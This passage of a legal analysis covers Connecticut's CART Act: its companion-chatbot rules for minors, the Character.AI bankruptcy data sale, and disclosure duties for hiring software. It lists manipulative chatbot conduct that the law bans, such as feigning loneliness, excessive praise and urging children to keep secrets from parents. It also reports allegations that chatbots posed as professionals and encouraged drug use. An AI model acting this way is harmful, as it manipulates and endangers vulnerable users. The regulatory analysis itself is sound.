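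In this case, Tong joined a coalition that could share the cost, accepted a long investigation, and used general claims about harm and deception to win detailed rules that no statute then required. The same approach could suit a case against a major chatbot developer. It would be a poor fit for a small Connecticut company unknown in other states, which seems more likely to receive a warning and then make a modest payment, as TicketNetwork did.

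### Are the older laws enough?

Tong ended the memorandum by saying that his office had "the most effective tools available" to keep families safe and hold wrongdoers accountable. Yet less than three weeks earlier, his office had argued in the enforcement report that "standalone, specific chatbot legislation is necessary". When the CART Act passed on 1 May, he said in the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Statement on Final Passage of Legislation* (2026) that "neither state nor federal law has kept pace" with AI, and promised that his office would remain "vigilant and aggressive in using all legal tools available".

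These statements can both be true, because the most effective tools available may still not be good enough. Tong's memorandum itself mentions the need for further legislation. An attorney general also has reasons to say both, since companies are more likely to comply if they believe existing law covers them, and pointing out gaps in that law makes legislators more likely to act.

The older laws seem strong where someone uses AI to do something that was already illegal. Landlords are still coordinating rents when they do it through software, and RealPage has not persuaded the court to dismiss the case. A fake review is deceptive whether a person or a program wrote it. The office may need technical experts for such cases, but not a new legal theory.

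The older laws are weaker where the harm comes from how a product is designed, or from something the company never said. The Meta case shows that the state can win on design, but the settlement came five years after the investigation began, and the states had to be ready to prove at trial what Meta knew and what its features did to children. Connecticut's new social media rules bar notifications to minors between 9 p.m. and 8 a.m. unless a parent agrees. Once the rules apply, the state will be able to prove a breach with a record of one notification sent to a minor at 10 p.m. without a parent's consent.

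Sometimes the office needs information before it can tell which law to use. On 13 October 2026, Tong and the state's consumer counsel, Claire Coleman, asked the Public Utilities Regulatory Authority to review how utilities use AI, citing security risks, privacy risks and false information. The regulator can examine the whole industry without Tong first identifying a company that has broken the law.

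Other states have sued over chatbots under general consumer protection laws. Levy (2026) reported in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that the plaintiffs accused the company of giving dangerous medical advice and harming children, among other things. Connecticut was not among the eight, but CUTPA would let Tong make similar claims without waiting until January.

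## Companion chatbots and children

The CART Act's chatbot rules are in sections 4 to 6, which take effect on 1 January 2027. Section 5 protects users of every age from chatbots that ignore talk of suicide or pretend to be human, and section 6 adds a longer list of restrictions when the user is under 18. Both sections apply only to AI companions, so many companies will probably start by arguing that their product isn't one.

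### Which chatbots count as companions

The Connecticut General Assembly defined an AI companion by what it can do, not by how a company advertises it. The definition covers any AI that people can talk to in ordinary language, that gives adaptive, human-like replies, and that "is able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". A virtual girlfriend app qualifies, and a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT probably does too if it remembers earlier conversations, even though many people use it mainly for work or homework.

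There are seven exceptions. The broadest covers a chatbot that people use only for purposes such as customer service, internal research, education or financial services, as long as nobody markets it as a companion. A homework helper that also consoles students after a breakup arguably loses this exception, because students don't use it only for education. A video game character is exempt if it sticks to the game and can't discuss mental health, self-harm or sex. Other exceptions cover smart speakers that are unlikely to inspire emotional attachment, narrow classroom and health care tools, and programs that do one specific task.

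Companies that supply a model to another business are also exempt, to the extent that they don't solely determine how the model reaches users. If a two-person startup builds a companion on a large developer's model, the startup normally has to comply and the developer doesn't. Tong's office may therefore find that the company responsible for a harmful chatbot is small, based abroad or unable to pay a penalty. A developer that runs its own chatbot app can't rely on this exception.

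Character.AI is a harder case. Its users create chatbot characters and publish them for other people to talk to, as Giella explains in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. The company could argue that these users determine what the characters are for, but that argument seems weak because the company still runs the app and controls how every character appears in it.

### Protection for users of any age

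Under section 5, an operator may not provide a companion chatbot to anyone in Connecticut unless the chatbot has a safety protocol. The protocol must use evidence-based methods to detect messages "clearly indicating" a risk of suicide, self-harm or imminent physical violence, and include measures to stop the chatbot from encouraging any of these. When a user sends such a message, the chatbot must refer them to suitable resources, including the 988 suicide prevention line. If the user later sends another, the chatbot must refer them to mental health services in line with clinical best practice.

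The word "clearly" leaves room for argument. A user who writes that she wants to kill herself has clearly expressed a risk, but one who writes that her family would be happier without her may not have. An operator that missed the second message could argue that the risk was not clearly expressed, although a good detection system would presumably catch both.

Operators must also post the protocol prominently on their websites, so Tong's office could easily start by checking for it. On the first working day of January, an investigator could visit the websites of 20 companion apps and note which ones have no protocol. That would be nearly all the evidence needed for a case about a missing protocol, while a case about a bad one would need experts to explain why its methods aren't evidence-based.

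Every operator must have reasonable measures to stop its companion from claiming to be human, whether or not the user asks. If a reasonable user would mistake the companion for a human, the operator must also display a notice. It can either keep a written label on the screen throughout the conversation or give a notice at the start of the day's first conversation and repeat it during continuous use, at least every hour for minors and every three hours for adults.

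A company can avoid the hourly reminder by keeping a permanent line of text at the top of the screen, and it may not owe any notice if its product is obviously a chatbot. But the duty is stricter than the rest of the chatbot rules in one respect, because the hourly interval depends on the user's actual age and section 5 has no exception for an operator that thought the user was an adult. A cautious company without a permanent label would therefore remind every user every hour.

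### What a companion may not do with a minor

Section 6 requires operators to have measures that "meet or exceed industry standards" to prevent several kinds of conduct. A companion may not encourage a minor to self-harm, hurt others, develop disordered eating or use alcohol or drugs illegally. It may not discourage the minor from seeking help from a licensed professional or an appropriate adult, and it may not engage in any romantic, erotic or sexually explicit interaction.

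Companions that offer mental health services to minors must meet further conditions. The operator must have designed the product for that purpose, its developers must follow clinical best practice, and every conversation must begin with a statement that the chatbot is not a licensed mental health professional. The operator of an ordinary companion app with a popular "therapist" character would struggle to meet these conditions.

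The act also lists eight manipulative techniques for prolonging a minor's use of a companion:

- prompting the minor to use the chatbot for emotional support or company
- praising the minor excessively
- imitating a romantic relationship or building a romantic bond
- feigning distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when the minor wants to stop, cut back or delete the account
- trying to isolate the minor from family and friends, or to make the minor depend on the chatbot alone for emotional support
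- encouraging the minor to keep things from a parent or another trusted adult
- discouraging breaks, or suggesting that the minor come back often
- asking for a gift or purchase as a condition of keeping the relationship going

A model could do several of these things without anybody at the company planning it. Developers often train chatbots on people's ratings of their replies, and people tend to like praise. The act covers techniques "intended to extend interaction", but it isn't clear whose intention counts. An operator would say that no employee told the chatbot to act lonely. Tong's office would probably look for internal documents showing that managers knew about the behavior and kept it because it made conversations longer. Section 6 helps with such a case because it separately requires measures against optimizing engagement in a way that disregards the other restrictions.

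The phrase "industry standards" may cause even more trouble, because the act doesn't name any. If every company does little, each could claim to meet the standard. Giella reports that in 2025 Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. The company described its steps as "more conservative than our peers", so a competitor could argue that those steps went beyond the industry standard.

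Finally, operators must offer minors and their parents tools to manage screen time and account settings. The act doesn't require operators to tell parents that a child has an account, so these tools won't help a parent who doesn't know about the account.

### How much an operator has to know about age

The restrictions in section 6 apply when an operator "knows, or has reason to believe" that a user is under 18. The act doesn't require operators to verify users' ages, but they can't ignore strong evidence that a user is a minor, such as a birth date on the account or repeated messages about middle school.

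A separate defense protects an operator that knew or had reason to believe, before it provided the companion, that the user was an adult. This defense is harder to apply when the evidence conflicts. For example, a 15-year-old might enter a false birth date when she signs up and mention her tenth-grade homework a month later. The operator could argue that the birth date gave it reason to believe she was an adult before it provided the companion, and that the defense then covers every later conversation. Tong's office could reply that the operator provides the companion again each time she logs in, and that by her next login it also has her messages about homework.

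The office's argument seems better, though the text leaves a judge some room to disagree. On the operator's reading, one false entry in a sign-up form would exempt the operator from most of section 6 for as long as the account existed, and many teenagers know to lie about their age. The defense doesn't extend to the parental tools, but those also depend on whether the operator has reason to believe the user is a minor.

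### Whether parents could sue

Section 5 contains the act's full wording against private suits, which is the word "solely" followed by two sentences that rule out section 42-110g of CUTPA and any private right of action. Section 6, which protects children, includes the word "solely" but not those two sentences.

A parent's lawyer could use that difference to argue that section 6 does not bar private suits. A breach of section 6 is still an unfair or deceptive practice, and nothing in the section excludes section 42-110g, the usual route for private suits. Courts usually try to read a statute so that every sentence has an effect, and they often assume that different wording within one act is deliberate. If "solely" were enough to bar private suits, the two extra sentences in section 5 would be redundant.

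The reply is that "solely" has a plain meaning, and a parent who sues over a breach of section 6 is trying to enforce it. Lawyers often repeat themselves to be safe, so the repetition in section 5 doesn't prove that the shorter version means something else. The social media rules in the same act don't include "solely", which suggests that legislators left the word out when they wanted ordinary CUTPA enforcement. It would also be odd for them to let parents sue over excessive praise but not over a missing suicide protocol.

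The second reading is stronger, and it fits Wiggin and Dana's view that private litigation is the smaller worry for technology companies. The gap looks more like a drafting mistake than a deliberate choice. Even if a court accepted the parent's reading, CUTPA would still require a loss of money or property, and in many cases that loss might be a few months of subscription fees.

The omission could still matter indirectly. In a negligence suit, a parent's lawyer might cite section 6 as evidence of how a reasonable operator treats children. An operator would have a stronger response if the lawyer cited section 5 that way, because the law bars courts from basing a private right of action on that section.

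### What the office did before the act

Tong's office began pressing chatbot companies before Connecticut had any chatbot rules. The coalition letter he joined in December 2025 went to the largest developers and to specialist companion makers such as Replika and Nomi AI. According to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Joins Bipartisan Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025), the coalition asked the companies to arrange meetings and commit to changes by 16 January 2026. Such a letter has no legal force, but it makes it harder for a company to claim later that it did not know about the risk, which could help a state prove that a violation was wilful.

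The deaths that the coalition listed were those of two teenagers, aged 14 and 16, and four adults, so the heading "Chatbots and Kids" doesn't cover them all. The Connecticut case was a murder-suicide involving a 56-year-old man and his 83-year-old mother. Section 6 would not have applied to it, and Section 5 might have helped only if the man had clearly told the chatbot that he was about to hurt himself or someone else.

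On 5 February 2026, Tong presented his office's annual privacy report at a press conference, which Inside Investigator covered in *Tong, Maroney discuss new data privacy report*. State Senator James Maroney joined him in calling for new protections. In the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Releases Updated Report on Connecticut Data Privacy Act* (2026), Maroney said that legislators had not anticipated the harms of companion chatbots when they passed the original privacy law four years earlier. The office also disclosed for the first time that it was investigating children's safety on messaging, gaming and chatbot services.

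The Connecticut Attorney General's *CTDPA Enforcement Report* (2026) states that the office "continues to investigate a technology company that provides a chatbot platform" over alleged harm to minors from certain design features. The report gives few other details and does not name the company. Neither does the law firm Kelley Drye's summary, *Connecticut's Privacy Report Highlights Rising Expectations for Businesses*.

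The office lists the case among its investigations under the CTDPA's rules for minors, which restrict design features that keep young people online and require companies to take reasonable care to avoid a heightened risk of harm to minors. It also says CUTPA applies to chatbot providers, so a lawsuit would probably include claims under both laws.

Character.AI is the obvious guess for the target. Several states began investigating the company after a 2024 lawsuit over the suicide of a boy who had used its chatbots, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell Seeks Consumer Protections In Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The Connecticut office's description fits Character.AI well, but it also fits other companies. By early December 2026, Tong had not publicly identified the target or announced a lawsuit or settlement in the case. He has named the targets of other investigations,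 including the messaging app Kik, so his silence may simply mean the office isn't ready to make an accusation.

### One teenager's chats, before and after January

Suppose a 15-year-old in New Haven pays $10 a month for a companion app. She gave a birth date that made her 19, but has since told the chatbot that she is in tenth grade. The chatbot tells her that it loves her, asks her not to tell her mother about their conversations, and says it will be lonely whenever she logs off. One night she writes that she wants to hurt herself, and the chatbot makes a joke. Her mother finds the chats and complains to Tong's office.

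The office's options depend on when the conversations took place.

| Possible claim | Chats in December 2026 | Chats in February 2027 | Main thing to prove | Likely defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTDPA rules for minors | Yes | Yes | The company knew, or wilfully disregarded, that she was a minor and used a design feature that significantly extended her use | She gave an adult's birth date, and nobody designed the behavior |
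| CUTPA's general ban | Yes | Yes | The practice was unfair, or the company misled users about safety | The company promised nothing specific and broke no rule |
| Section 5 of the CART Act | No | Yes | The protocol was missing or inadequate | The protocol was sound but missed one message |
| Section 6 of the CART Act | No | Yes | The company had reason to believe she was a minor and lacked measures that met industry standards | The company believed she was an adult, or did as much as its competitors |

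In December, the CTDPA would probably be the office's best tool because it bans addictive design features for minors. CT by the Numbers reported in *Attorney General Tong Warns Big Tech* that Tong's guidance included this ban. Having a chatbot say it is lonely when a child leaves could be such a feature. The office would have to show that the company had built the behavior into its product, or at least knew about it and kept it. The CTDPA should cover even a small app maker that stores conversations about self-harm, since those probably count as sensitive health data.

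The hard part would be age. Under the CTDPA, the office would need to show that the company knew she was a minor or deliberately avoided finding out. It isn't enough that a careful company would have guessed. Her message about tenth grade is in the company's records, but perhaps no employee ever read it. The case would be much stronger if the company scanned chats for clues about age to choose advertisements but ignored the same clues when deciding how to protect her.

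The office could add a CUTPA claim modeled on the case against Meta. A company that advertised its companion app as safe for teenagers could face much the same charges of harmful design and deception. Tong might even cite section 6, which legislators had already passed by then, to show that the practice offended public policy. The company would answer that legislators had deliberately given it until January to comply.

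The February chats would allow a more direct case, though not an automatic one. The office would no longer need to persuade a judge that romantic messages to a 15-year-old are unfair, because section 6 settles that. It would also be enough that the company had reason to believe she was a minor, and the homework messages would probably supply that reason. The December messages couldn't be violations of the CART Act, but they could help show what the company had already learned about her age.

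The chats alone wouldn't prove the case, because one bad conversation could happen despite good measures. To show a pattern, the office could open accounts in a teenager's name and record what the chatbot did. It has some experience with such testing from its privacy investigations, in which it tested a fertility tracker and a children's game on iOS and Android phones. It could also demand the company's CTDPA assessment of risks to minors and compare it with the measures in place.

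The self-harm message would be the simplest part of a February case if the company had posted no protocol. If it had one, its lawyers would say that no detection system is perfect. They might also argue that the First Amendment protects the chatbot's output.

The office would probably treat the complaint as a lead rather than as a lawsuit in itself. The maximum penalty is $5,000 for each wilful violation, so a case about one girl would yield a small sum. The total would be far larger if the office could show that the same failure affected every minor in the state who used the app.

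### The suits against OpenAI

Eight states brought claims against OpenAI in the fall of 2026, before Connecticut's chatbot law was due to take effect in January. Connecticut could have brought similar claims under CUTPA, so the lack of a chatbot law in force can't fully explain why it didn't join them.

Through a lawsuit, a state can obtain internal documents under a court's supervision and, if the state wins, an order to change the product. But lawsuits are slow and expensive. The states would have to connect the company's design choices to the harm, and OpenAI can afford a long defense better than most companies. Tong may have preferred to finish his own investigation first, or to sue later under a specific statute. He may also have lacked the staff.

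Connecticut could stay out and still share in a future settlement. More than 40 states sued Meta in October 2023, but the settlement in August 2026 resolved claims by 51 attorneys general, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *CT AG Focused on Privacy Announces 2 Settlements with Meta, TaxAct* (2026). But states that join late have less influence over the terms, and Connecticut helped lead the Meta investigation from the start.

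### The Character.AI bankruptcy

Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 and planned to sell all or most of its assets, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Two days later, 40 attorneys general filed a notice asking for protections for children and consumers in any sale. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) lists Connecticut among the signatories.

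The conduct alleged in the notice resembles what section 6 will restrict. According to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026), the company's chatbots had posed as adults and licensed professionals, exposed young users to sexualized and violent conduct, and encouraged children to use illegal drugs and hide content from their parents. The states had not proved any of this at trial. Earlier in 2026, Character.AI had settled several lawsuits accusing it of pushing teenagers toward self-harm and suicide.

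In November the dispute turned to the users' data. The company had chosen a lead bidder, the day-old Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, whose offer would set the minimum for an auction on 1 December. Forty-two attorneys general objected on 24 November. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026) put the number of affected US accounts at more than 21 million, including more than 2.1 million belonging to registered minors.

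Connecticut also signed this objection, and had joined an earlier one against a separate license for Disney. Greenwich Free Press' *CT Attorney General Tong Challenges Plan to Auction off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* quotes Tong accusing the company of wanting to "auction off those private chat records and personal details to a shady buyer". The states mainly objected that the proposed contract didn't require the buyer to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or honor requests to delete data. The buyer could also have resold the chats, including conversations about suicide and eating disorders.

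The states asked the court to reject the terms and the lead bidder. At a minimum, they wanted any sale to exclude children's chats and other sensitive data and to include protections for users. They also argued that Character.AI's service appeared to break existing consumer protection laws and would also violate the chatbot laws taking effect on 1 January in Connecticut and other states. This argument is probably the clearest indication so far of how Tong would connect the two kinds of law. He treats the CART Act as making more explicit what CUTPA already prohibits.

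The judge let Smirks and Pangs remain the lead bidder but made Character.AI reveal who was behind it. Harrison Dupré reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026) that the backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. The day before the auction, Hong reported in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (2026) that the $10 million deal still put no privacy limits on the buyer.

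Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. According to the company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the buyer will keep the platform running, and adult users' accounts and chat histories will move with it, but the accounts and associated data of users under 18 will not. Disney won a license to some of the company's intellectual property, along with certain legal claims, for $20 million. Dent (2026), in *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand*, still called the winning bidder a "mystery company".

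The exclusion of minors' accounts matches one of the states' central demands, and their objections very likely contributed to it, though the company doesn't credit them. But teenagers who registered as adults will presumably have their chats transferred along with the adults' chats, and adults who confided in a "therapist" character will have to trust the buyer's promise to maintain high privacy standards. The court must also approve the sales, at a hearing scheduled for 7 and 8 December.

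The bankruptcy limits what Connecticut could recover for past conduct. A state can usually continue a consumer protection case against a bankrupt company, but it has to seek payment of any penalty alongside other creditors. Buyers in this kind of sale often take the assets free of most earlier claims. If Character.AI is the company that Tong's office has been investigating, the investigation may now be more useful for understanding the new owner's product than for recovering money.

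Character.AI expects to complete the sales on or about 31 December, one day before Connecticut's chatbot rules begin. In October, the states warned that the company's limits on minors were voluntary and that a buyer could reverse them. Smirks and Pangs could still let teenagers back into open-ended conversations after the sale, but in Connecticut it would have to meet section 6's requirements from the start.

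## AI in hiring and employment

In his September notice, Tong also promised protection at work. The CART Act provides it mostly by requiring employers to tell people when software helps judge them. Employers can still use the software, and sections 7 to 12 don't require it to be accurate or fair. Sections 13 and 14 cover discrimination by amending older laws that a different agency enforces.

### Which software counts

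Connecticut's AI law defines employment decision technology as any technology that processes personal data and uses computation to produce an output, such as a score or ranking, that is a substantial factor in an employment decision. The definition doesn't mention artificial intelligence. A résumé screener built on a large language model qualifies, but so could a spreadsheet that awards applicants points for years of experience. The law's exceptions include spreadsheets, word processors, databases and spam filters, but only when they don't make or materially influence the decision.

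Much therefore depends on the term "substantial factor", which the act defines as one that "meaningfully alters the outcome" of a decision about an individual. Suppose 400 people apply for a job, software ranks them, and a recruiter reads only the top 40 applications. The ranking probably altered the outcome for many of the other 360, even though a human made the final choice. If the recruiter had read all 400 applications first and then hired the person she already preferred, the employer could call its use of the software incidental, which is another exception. Many employers will fall between these two cases. An investigator could compare the rankings with the interview list, and an employer that never interviewed anyone below a certain score would struggle to call the score incidental.

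Workforce Bulletin's *Connecticut Joins Growing Number of States Regulating Workplace AI*, a post by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, says the law doesn't cover programs that simply collect data for decisions by an employer's staff. That is right for a program that only stores applications, but a tool isn't necessarily exempt just because a human makes the final decision. The law's definition also includes output that only influences a decision, if the influence is large enough.

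Besides hiring, promotion, discipline and dismissal, the rules cover decisions about renewing employment, selecting people for training and setting terms of employment. The act excludes minor changes in tasks or hours, and decisions about health and safety, scheduling and planning, or productivity monitoring. Ropes & Gray's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law Covering Employment, Healthcare, and Online Safety* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, describes this as a line between managing workflow and judging people. A warehouse could track how fast each packer works without giving notice. If it then used the results to decide which packers to fire, it would have to notify them before deciding.

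The law sets no minimum number of employees, so a restaurant with a staff of five has the same duties as a bank. Seward & Kissel's *Connecticut Enacts New AI Law Impacting Employers* notes that it applies only to employers that do business in Connecticut and deploy the technology there, and only to decisions about people in the state. The act doesn't explain where a company "deploys" its software, which could make these limits hard to apply to remote hiring. For example, a New York company might use software on a server in Virginia to assess an applicant in Hartford.

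### What developers and employers must disclose

The disclosure duties apply to technology deployed from 1 October 2027. The developer must give the employer all the information it needs to make its own disclosures, but only if the product was marketed, configured, sold or licensed for employment decisions. A manager who pastes 50 résumés into a general chatbot and asks it to pick five has probably deployed employment decision technology. The chatbot's developer may not have to give the employer any information, because it never offered the product for hiring. The employer would still have to write the notice, using whatever it could find out.

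Mintz (2026), another law firm, notes that the act doesn't define the information a developer must hand over. This is a fair complaint from employers, who could get into trouble if a supplier doesn't provide what they need, but the required contents of the employer's notice make most of that information clear. Constangy's *Connecticut's new AI law creates compliance obligations for employers* explains that employers can also transfer the disclosure duties to the supplier by contract. The contract must state which duties the supplier has taken on, and Tong's office would then presumably pursue the supplier for breaching them.

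An employer that uses the technology to interact with people, for example in a first interview conducted by a chatbot, must tell them so in plain language unless it would be obvious to a reasonable person. Workforce Bulletin notes that the act doesn't explain what counts as obvious and advises employers to disclose anyway. One sentence at the start of the interview should be enough.

Before making a decision that relies on the technology, the employer must also send the applicant or employee a written notice containing:

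- the fact that the employer has deployed employment decision technology
- the technology's purpose and the nature of the decision
- its trade name
- the categories of personal data it will process, and how it will assess the data in reaching a decision
- the sources of the data
- the employer's contact information

The act requires employers to send this notice whether or not the decision is adverse. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research says employers must send it when the decision "is not adverse", but that limit would make little sense because employers have to send the notice before they know what the decision will be.

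The trade name may be useful because it would let Tong's office connect complaints about the same product from applicants to different companies. The explanation of how the software assesses personal data would help applicants most, but it is also what companies will most want to withhold. Under section 11, nobody has to disclose a trade secret or other legally protected information. A company that withholds information for this reason must notify the person who would have received it and state the basis for withholding it.

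That rule works well enough when the employer has the secret, but often the supplier will have it. FordHarrison's *Connecticut Enacts New AI Transparency Requirements for Employers* interprets the rule to mean that the supplier must tell the employer it is withholding information. The employer then can't tell applicants how the software scores them, because it doesn't know. It is unclear whether the employer must still tell applicants that information is missing. Tong's office would have good reason to insist on this, since applicants could otherwise receive an incomplete notice with no explanation.

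### The cure notice

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Under section 12, he "may" issue a cure notice before suing over a violation that occurs on or before 31 December 2027, if he determines that a cure is possible. If the business doesn't fix the violation within 60 days of receiving the notice, he may sue.

The disclosure duties take effect on 1 October 2027, so the cure provision covers only their first three months. FordHarrison reads the provision the same way.

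Some law firms have published different terms. Faegre Drinker's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Regulation* (2026) describes a mandatory cure period from 1 October 2026 to 30 September 2027, a presumption that a business used reasonable care if it complied with the act, and a defense for businesses that discover their own violations through adversarial testing. The enacted sections on employment contain none of these provisions, and the cure period would have ended the day before the disclosure duties began. The dates and the testing defense match the Connecticut General Assembly's (2025) analysis of Senate Bill 2, the failed 2025 bill, so the firm may have relied on an old draft.

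Workforce Bulletin gives the right end date but states that the attorney general "will provide" notice and a chance to cure. Ropes & Gray correctly calls the cure period discretionary. An employer that relied on either of the other two accounts might be sued unexpectedly.

Suppose an insurer in Hartford uses ranking software to fill a job on 15 November 2027 and never sends the applicants a written notice. Tong's office finds out, and the insurer receives a cure notice on 1 December. The insurer has until 30 January 2028 to cure the violation, and the office can sue if it doesn't. The deadline can fall in 2028 because the cutoff depends on when the violation occurred. For the same reason, the office could send the cure notice in March 2028. But if the insurer repeated the mistake on 3 January 2028, section 12 would not provide for a cure notice for that violation, though the office could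 still choose to send an informal warning.

It is less clear how the insurer could cure the November violation. The applicants should have received the notice before the insurer made its decision. Late letters would inform them, and a new procedure would protect future applicants, but neither would give the first group notice in time. Tong could decide that a cure is impossible and sue at once. More likely, his office would accept late letters and a corrected procedure, because otherwise the cure provision would rarely apply to the act's most important employment notice. TicketNetwork's CTDPA violation was easier to cure, since a company can correct a defective privacy notice at any time.

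### Suing without a cure notice

If Tong thought a cure was possible but sued the insurer without offering it the chance, the insurer's lawyers would cite the sentence in section 12 that lets him sue after a business fails to cure. They would argue that this sentence would be pointless if he could sue without first offering a chance to cure.

Other Connecticut laws suggest that Tong could sue without first sending a cure notice. The CTDPA's original cure clause, which the legal website FindLaw reproduces, has almost the same wording as section 12, except that it says the attorney general "shall" issue the notice. Section 42-529e, on online services for minors, made notices mandatory until the end of 2025 and optional after that, according to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal research site. The 2025 bill would also have made them mandatory for a year. Legislators knew how to require a cure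 notice but wrote "may" in the CART Act, so a court would probably conclude that Tong can sue without one. But if he did send a notice, the insurer would have a good argument that he must wait 60 days before suing over the same violation.

Colorado's revised AI law, by contrast, requires the attorney general to give 60 days' notice and a chance to cure, except for recurring violations, according to *Connecticut Enacts AI Framework While Colorado Scales Back Landmark AI Law*.

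Section 12 also gives businesses little basis for predicting what Tong will do, because it lists no factors for him to consider when deciding whether to offer a cure. Section 42-529e lists factors he may consider, such as the size of the company, the number of violations and the likelihood of public injury. His office could reasonably apply the same factors under Section 12, offering a cure to a small employer that misunderstood the rule and suing a large one that deliberately ignored it.

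The office's past use of cure notices is only a rough guide, because they were mandatory when it sent one to TicketNetwork in 2023. The Attorney General noted in an earlier report on the CTDPA that this "right to cure" would lapse after 31 December 2024. When TicketNetwork settled in 2025, Tong said the law had been in effect for two years and there was "no excuse for continued non-compliance", according to Fox Rothschild's *Connecticut AG Announces $85,000 CTDPA Fine* (2025). He could make a similar point to an employer that broke the hiring rules in November 2027, since it would have had almost 18 months to prepare.

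Finding violations may be harder than deciding what to do about them. EPIC directs people who think unlawful AI use has harmed them to the office's online complaint form, but applicants, like tenants, may never learn that software scored them. The office could instead ask a large developer of screening software which Connecticut employers use its product, then ask those employers for copies of their notices.

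### Discrimination and the human rights commission

An employer can still discriminate even if it gives proper notice, and section 13 says that using the technology is no defense. That rule has been in force since 1 October 2026 and covers race, sex, age, disability and several other characteristics. Section 14 extends it to sexual orientation and civil union status. Djuric (2026) explains in *Connecticut*, a note for the law firm DLA Piper, that the rule applies even if another company supplied the technology.

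Section 13 adds the rule to the part of the law that covers employers, but not to the part covering employment agencies. A staffing agency that tried to exploit this gap would probably fail, because discrimination by agencies was already illegal and the act doesn't give them a defense based on their use of software.

When the Commission on Human Rights and Opportunities or a court considers an employer's anti-bias testing, it may look at the quality, scope and recency of the tests and at how the employer responded to the results. An employer that discovers its software marks down older applicants will look careful if it corrects the problem, but if it carries on, it will have created evidence against itself.

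A worker would normally start such a case by complaining to the commission, and may later be able to take it to court. Many people who suspect discrimination today don't know which software the employer used or what data it processed. From October 2027, the new notices should give applicants this information, which could make such cases easier to bring.

To bring his own discrimination case, Tong would have to rely on the civil rights laws discussed in his February memorandum. Orrick's *Connecticut attorney general releases guidance on application of state and federal laws* (2026) lists employment among the areas where he claims authority over biased algorithms under those laws.

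A 2024 bill would have divided enforcement more clearly by barring the attorney general from suing over conduct that the commission was already pursuing, according to a summary by the Future of Privacy Forum (2024). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Setting the Stage* adds that the bill expressly preserved the commission's own authority. The employment sections of the CART Act contain neither provision, so the same round of hiring could expose an employer to both a discrimination complaint before the commission and a suit by Tong over missing notices.

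The two cases would require different evidence, which makes this overlap less troubling. Tong would have to prove that the employer owed applicants a notice and didn't send it, while the commission would have to examine whether the employer treated people unequally. The obvious arrangement would be for the commission to handle individual complaints and for Tong to concentrate on notices and on discrimination that affects many people, though the act doesn't require this.

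### Layoffs linked to AI

Since 1 October 2026, employers that file a federal WARN Act notice before a plant closing or mass layoff have also had to tell Connecticut's Labor Department whether the layoffs are related to their use of AI or "another technological change" (section 26).

Workforce Bulletin stresses that the question is why the employer is cutting jobs, not only whether software helped choose who would go. A company that used software for that choice might have a separate duty under section 10. From October 2027, a company that used newly deployed ranking software to pick 200 people for dismissal would have to send each of them a written notice before deciding.

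Employers can satisfy the layoff disclosure without revealing much, although Davis Polk says it "breaks new ground". The act doesn't define "related", so a bank that closed a call center six months after introducing a chatbot could attribute the closure to falling demand. The wording also combines AI with other technology, so an employer that answered yes might mean a chatbot or a new packing machine. The labor commissioner decides the form of the disclosure and could ask about AI and other technology separately.

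Tong has no obvious role in enforcing section 26, because it neither sets a penalty nor treats a false answer as an unfair trade practice. The disclosures are probably most useful as data. A University of Connecticut institute must report by 1 January 2027 on AI's effects on the state's workforce, including ways to track layoffs linked to AI, but by then it will have at most three months of disclosures to study.

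### Objections from employers and workers

The act rewards employers for testing their software for bias, but the results could help a worker who sues. Moore & Van Allen's *Connecticut Joins the AI Hiring Law Wave* advises employers to involve lawyers early, define the legal purpose of an audit and limit who sees it, to give them a better chance of keeping it confidential. But an employer that relies on an audit in its defense will have difficulty keeping the rest of it secret. Employers' best answer to this problem is to respond to what they find, because the act allows the commission to consider their response as well as the results. An employer that doesn't test may also keep discriminating without knowing it.

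Workers have reason to think the act gives them too little. *CT redoubles efforts to equip workforce for AI economy* (Lockhart, 2026) reported that business leaders hoped AI would raise productivity while workers were worried. The CART Act gives workers who learn that software will assess them no right to refuse, to correct mistakes in their data or to have a person review the result. The original 2025 bill would have made employers give the main reasons for an adverse decision. It would also have let people correct their data and appeal decisions based on inaccurate information, with human review where technically feasible. The Senate's amended version, described in Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2025), kept the rights to correct data and appeal.

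A practical defense of Connecticut's law is that the 2025 bill failed, and a narrower law helps workers more than a stronger bill that never passes. Davis Polk also considers the state's requirement to notify people before a decision arguably broader than those in Colorado and California. But Colorado's rule is clearly better for rejected applicants who want to know what went wrong, because it will entitle them to an explanation of the technology's role within 30 days, a right Connecticut applicants will not have.

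Unions also lost a provision on AI and collective bargaining agreements for state employees, which the Senate removed, according to the Office of Legislative Research. The act's working group may partly make up for this, since it will recommend ways to limit AI's negative effects on state employees. But labor organizations have only two of its 16 voting seats, compared with six for the AI industry, businesses that use AI and their trade associations.

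The weaker law also gives Tong less information. The original 2025 bill would have required businesses to tell him within 90 days if they discovered that a high-risk AI system had discriminated against at least 1,000 people. It would also have let him demand their assessments of the system's risks during an investigation. Under the CART Act, employers don't have to report such discrimination to him, and the employment sections don't require them to assess the risks. His office can still ask for any tests an employer ran voluntarily, but it first needs a reason to suspect that employer.

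## Paid AI subscriptions, whistleblowers at AI developers and marked media

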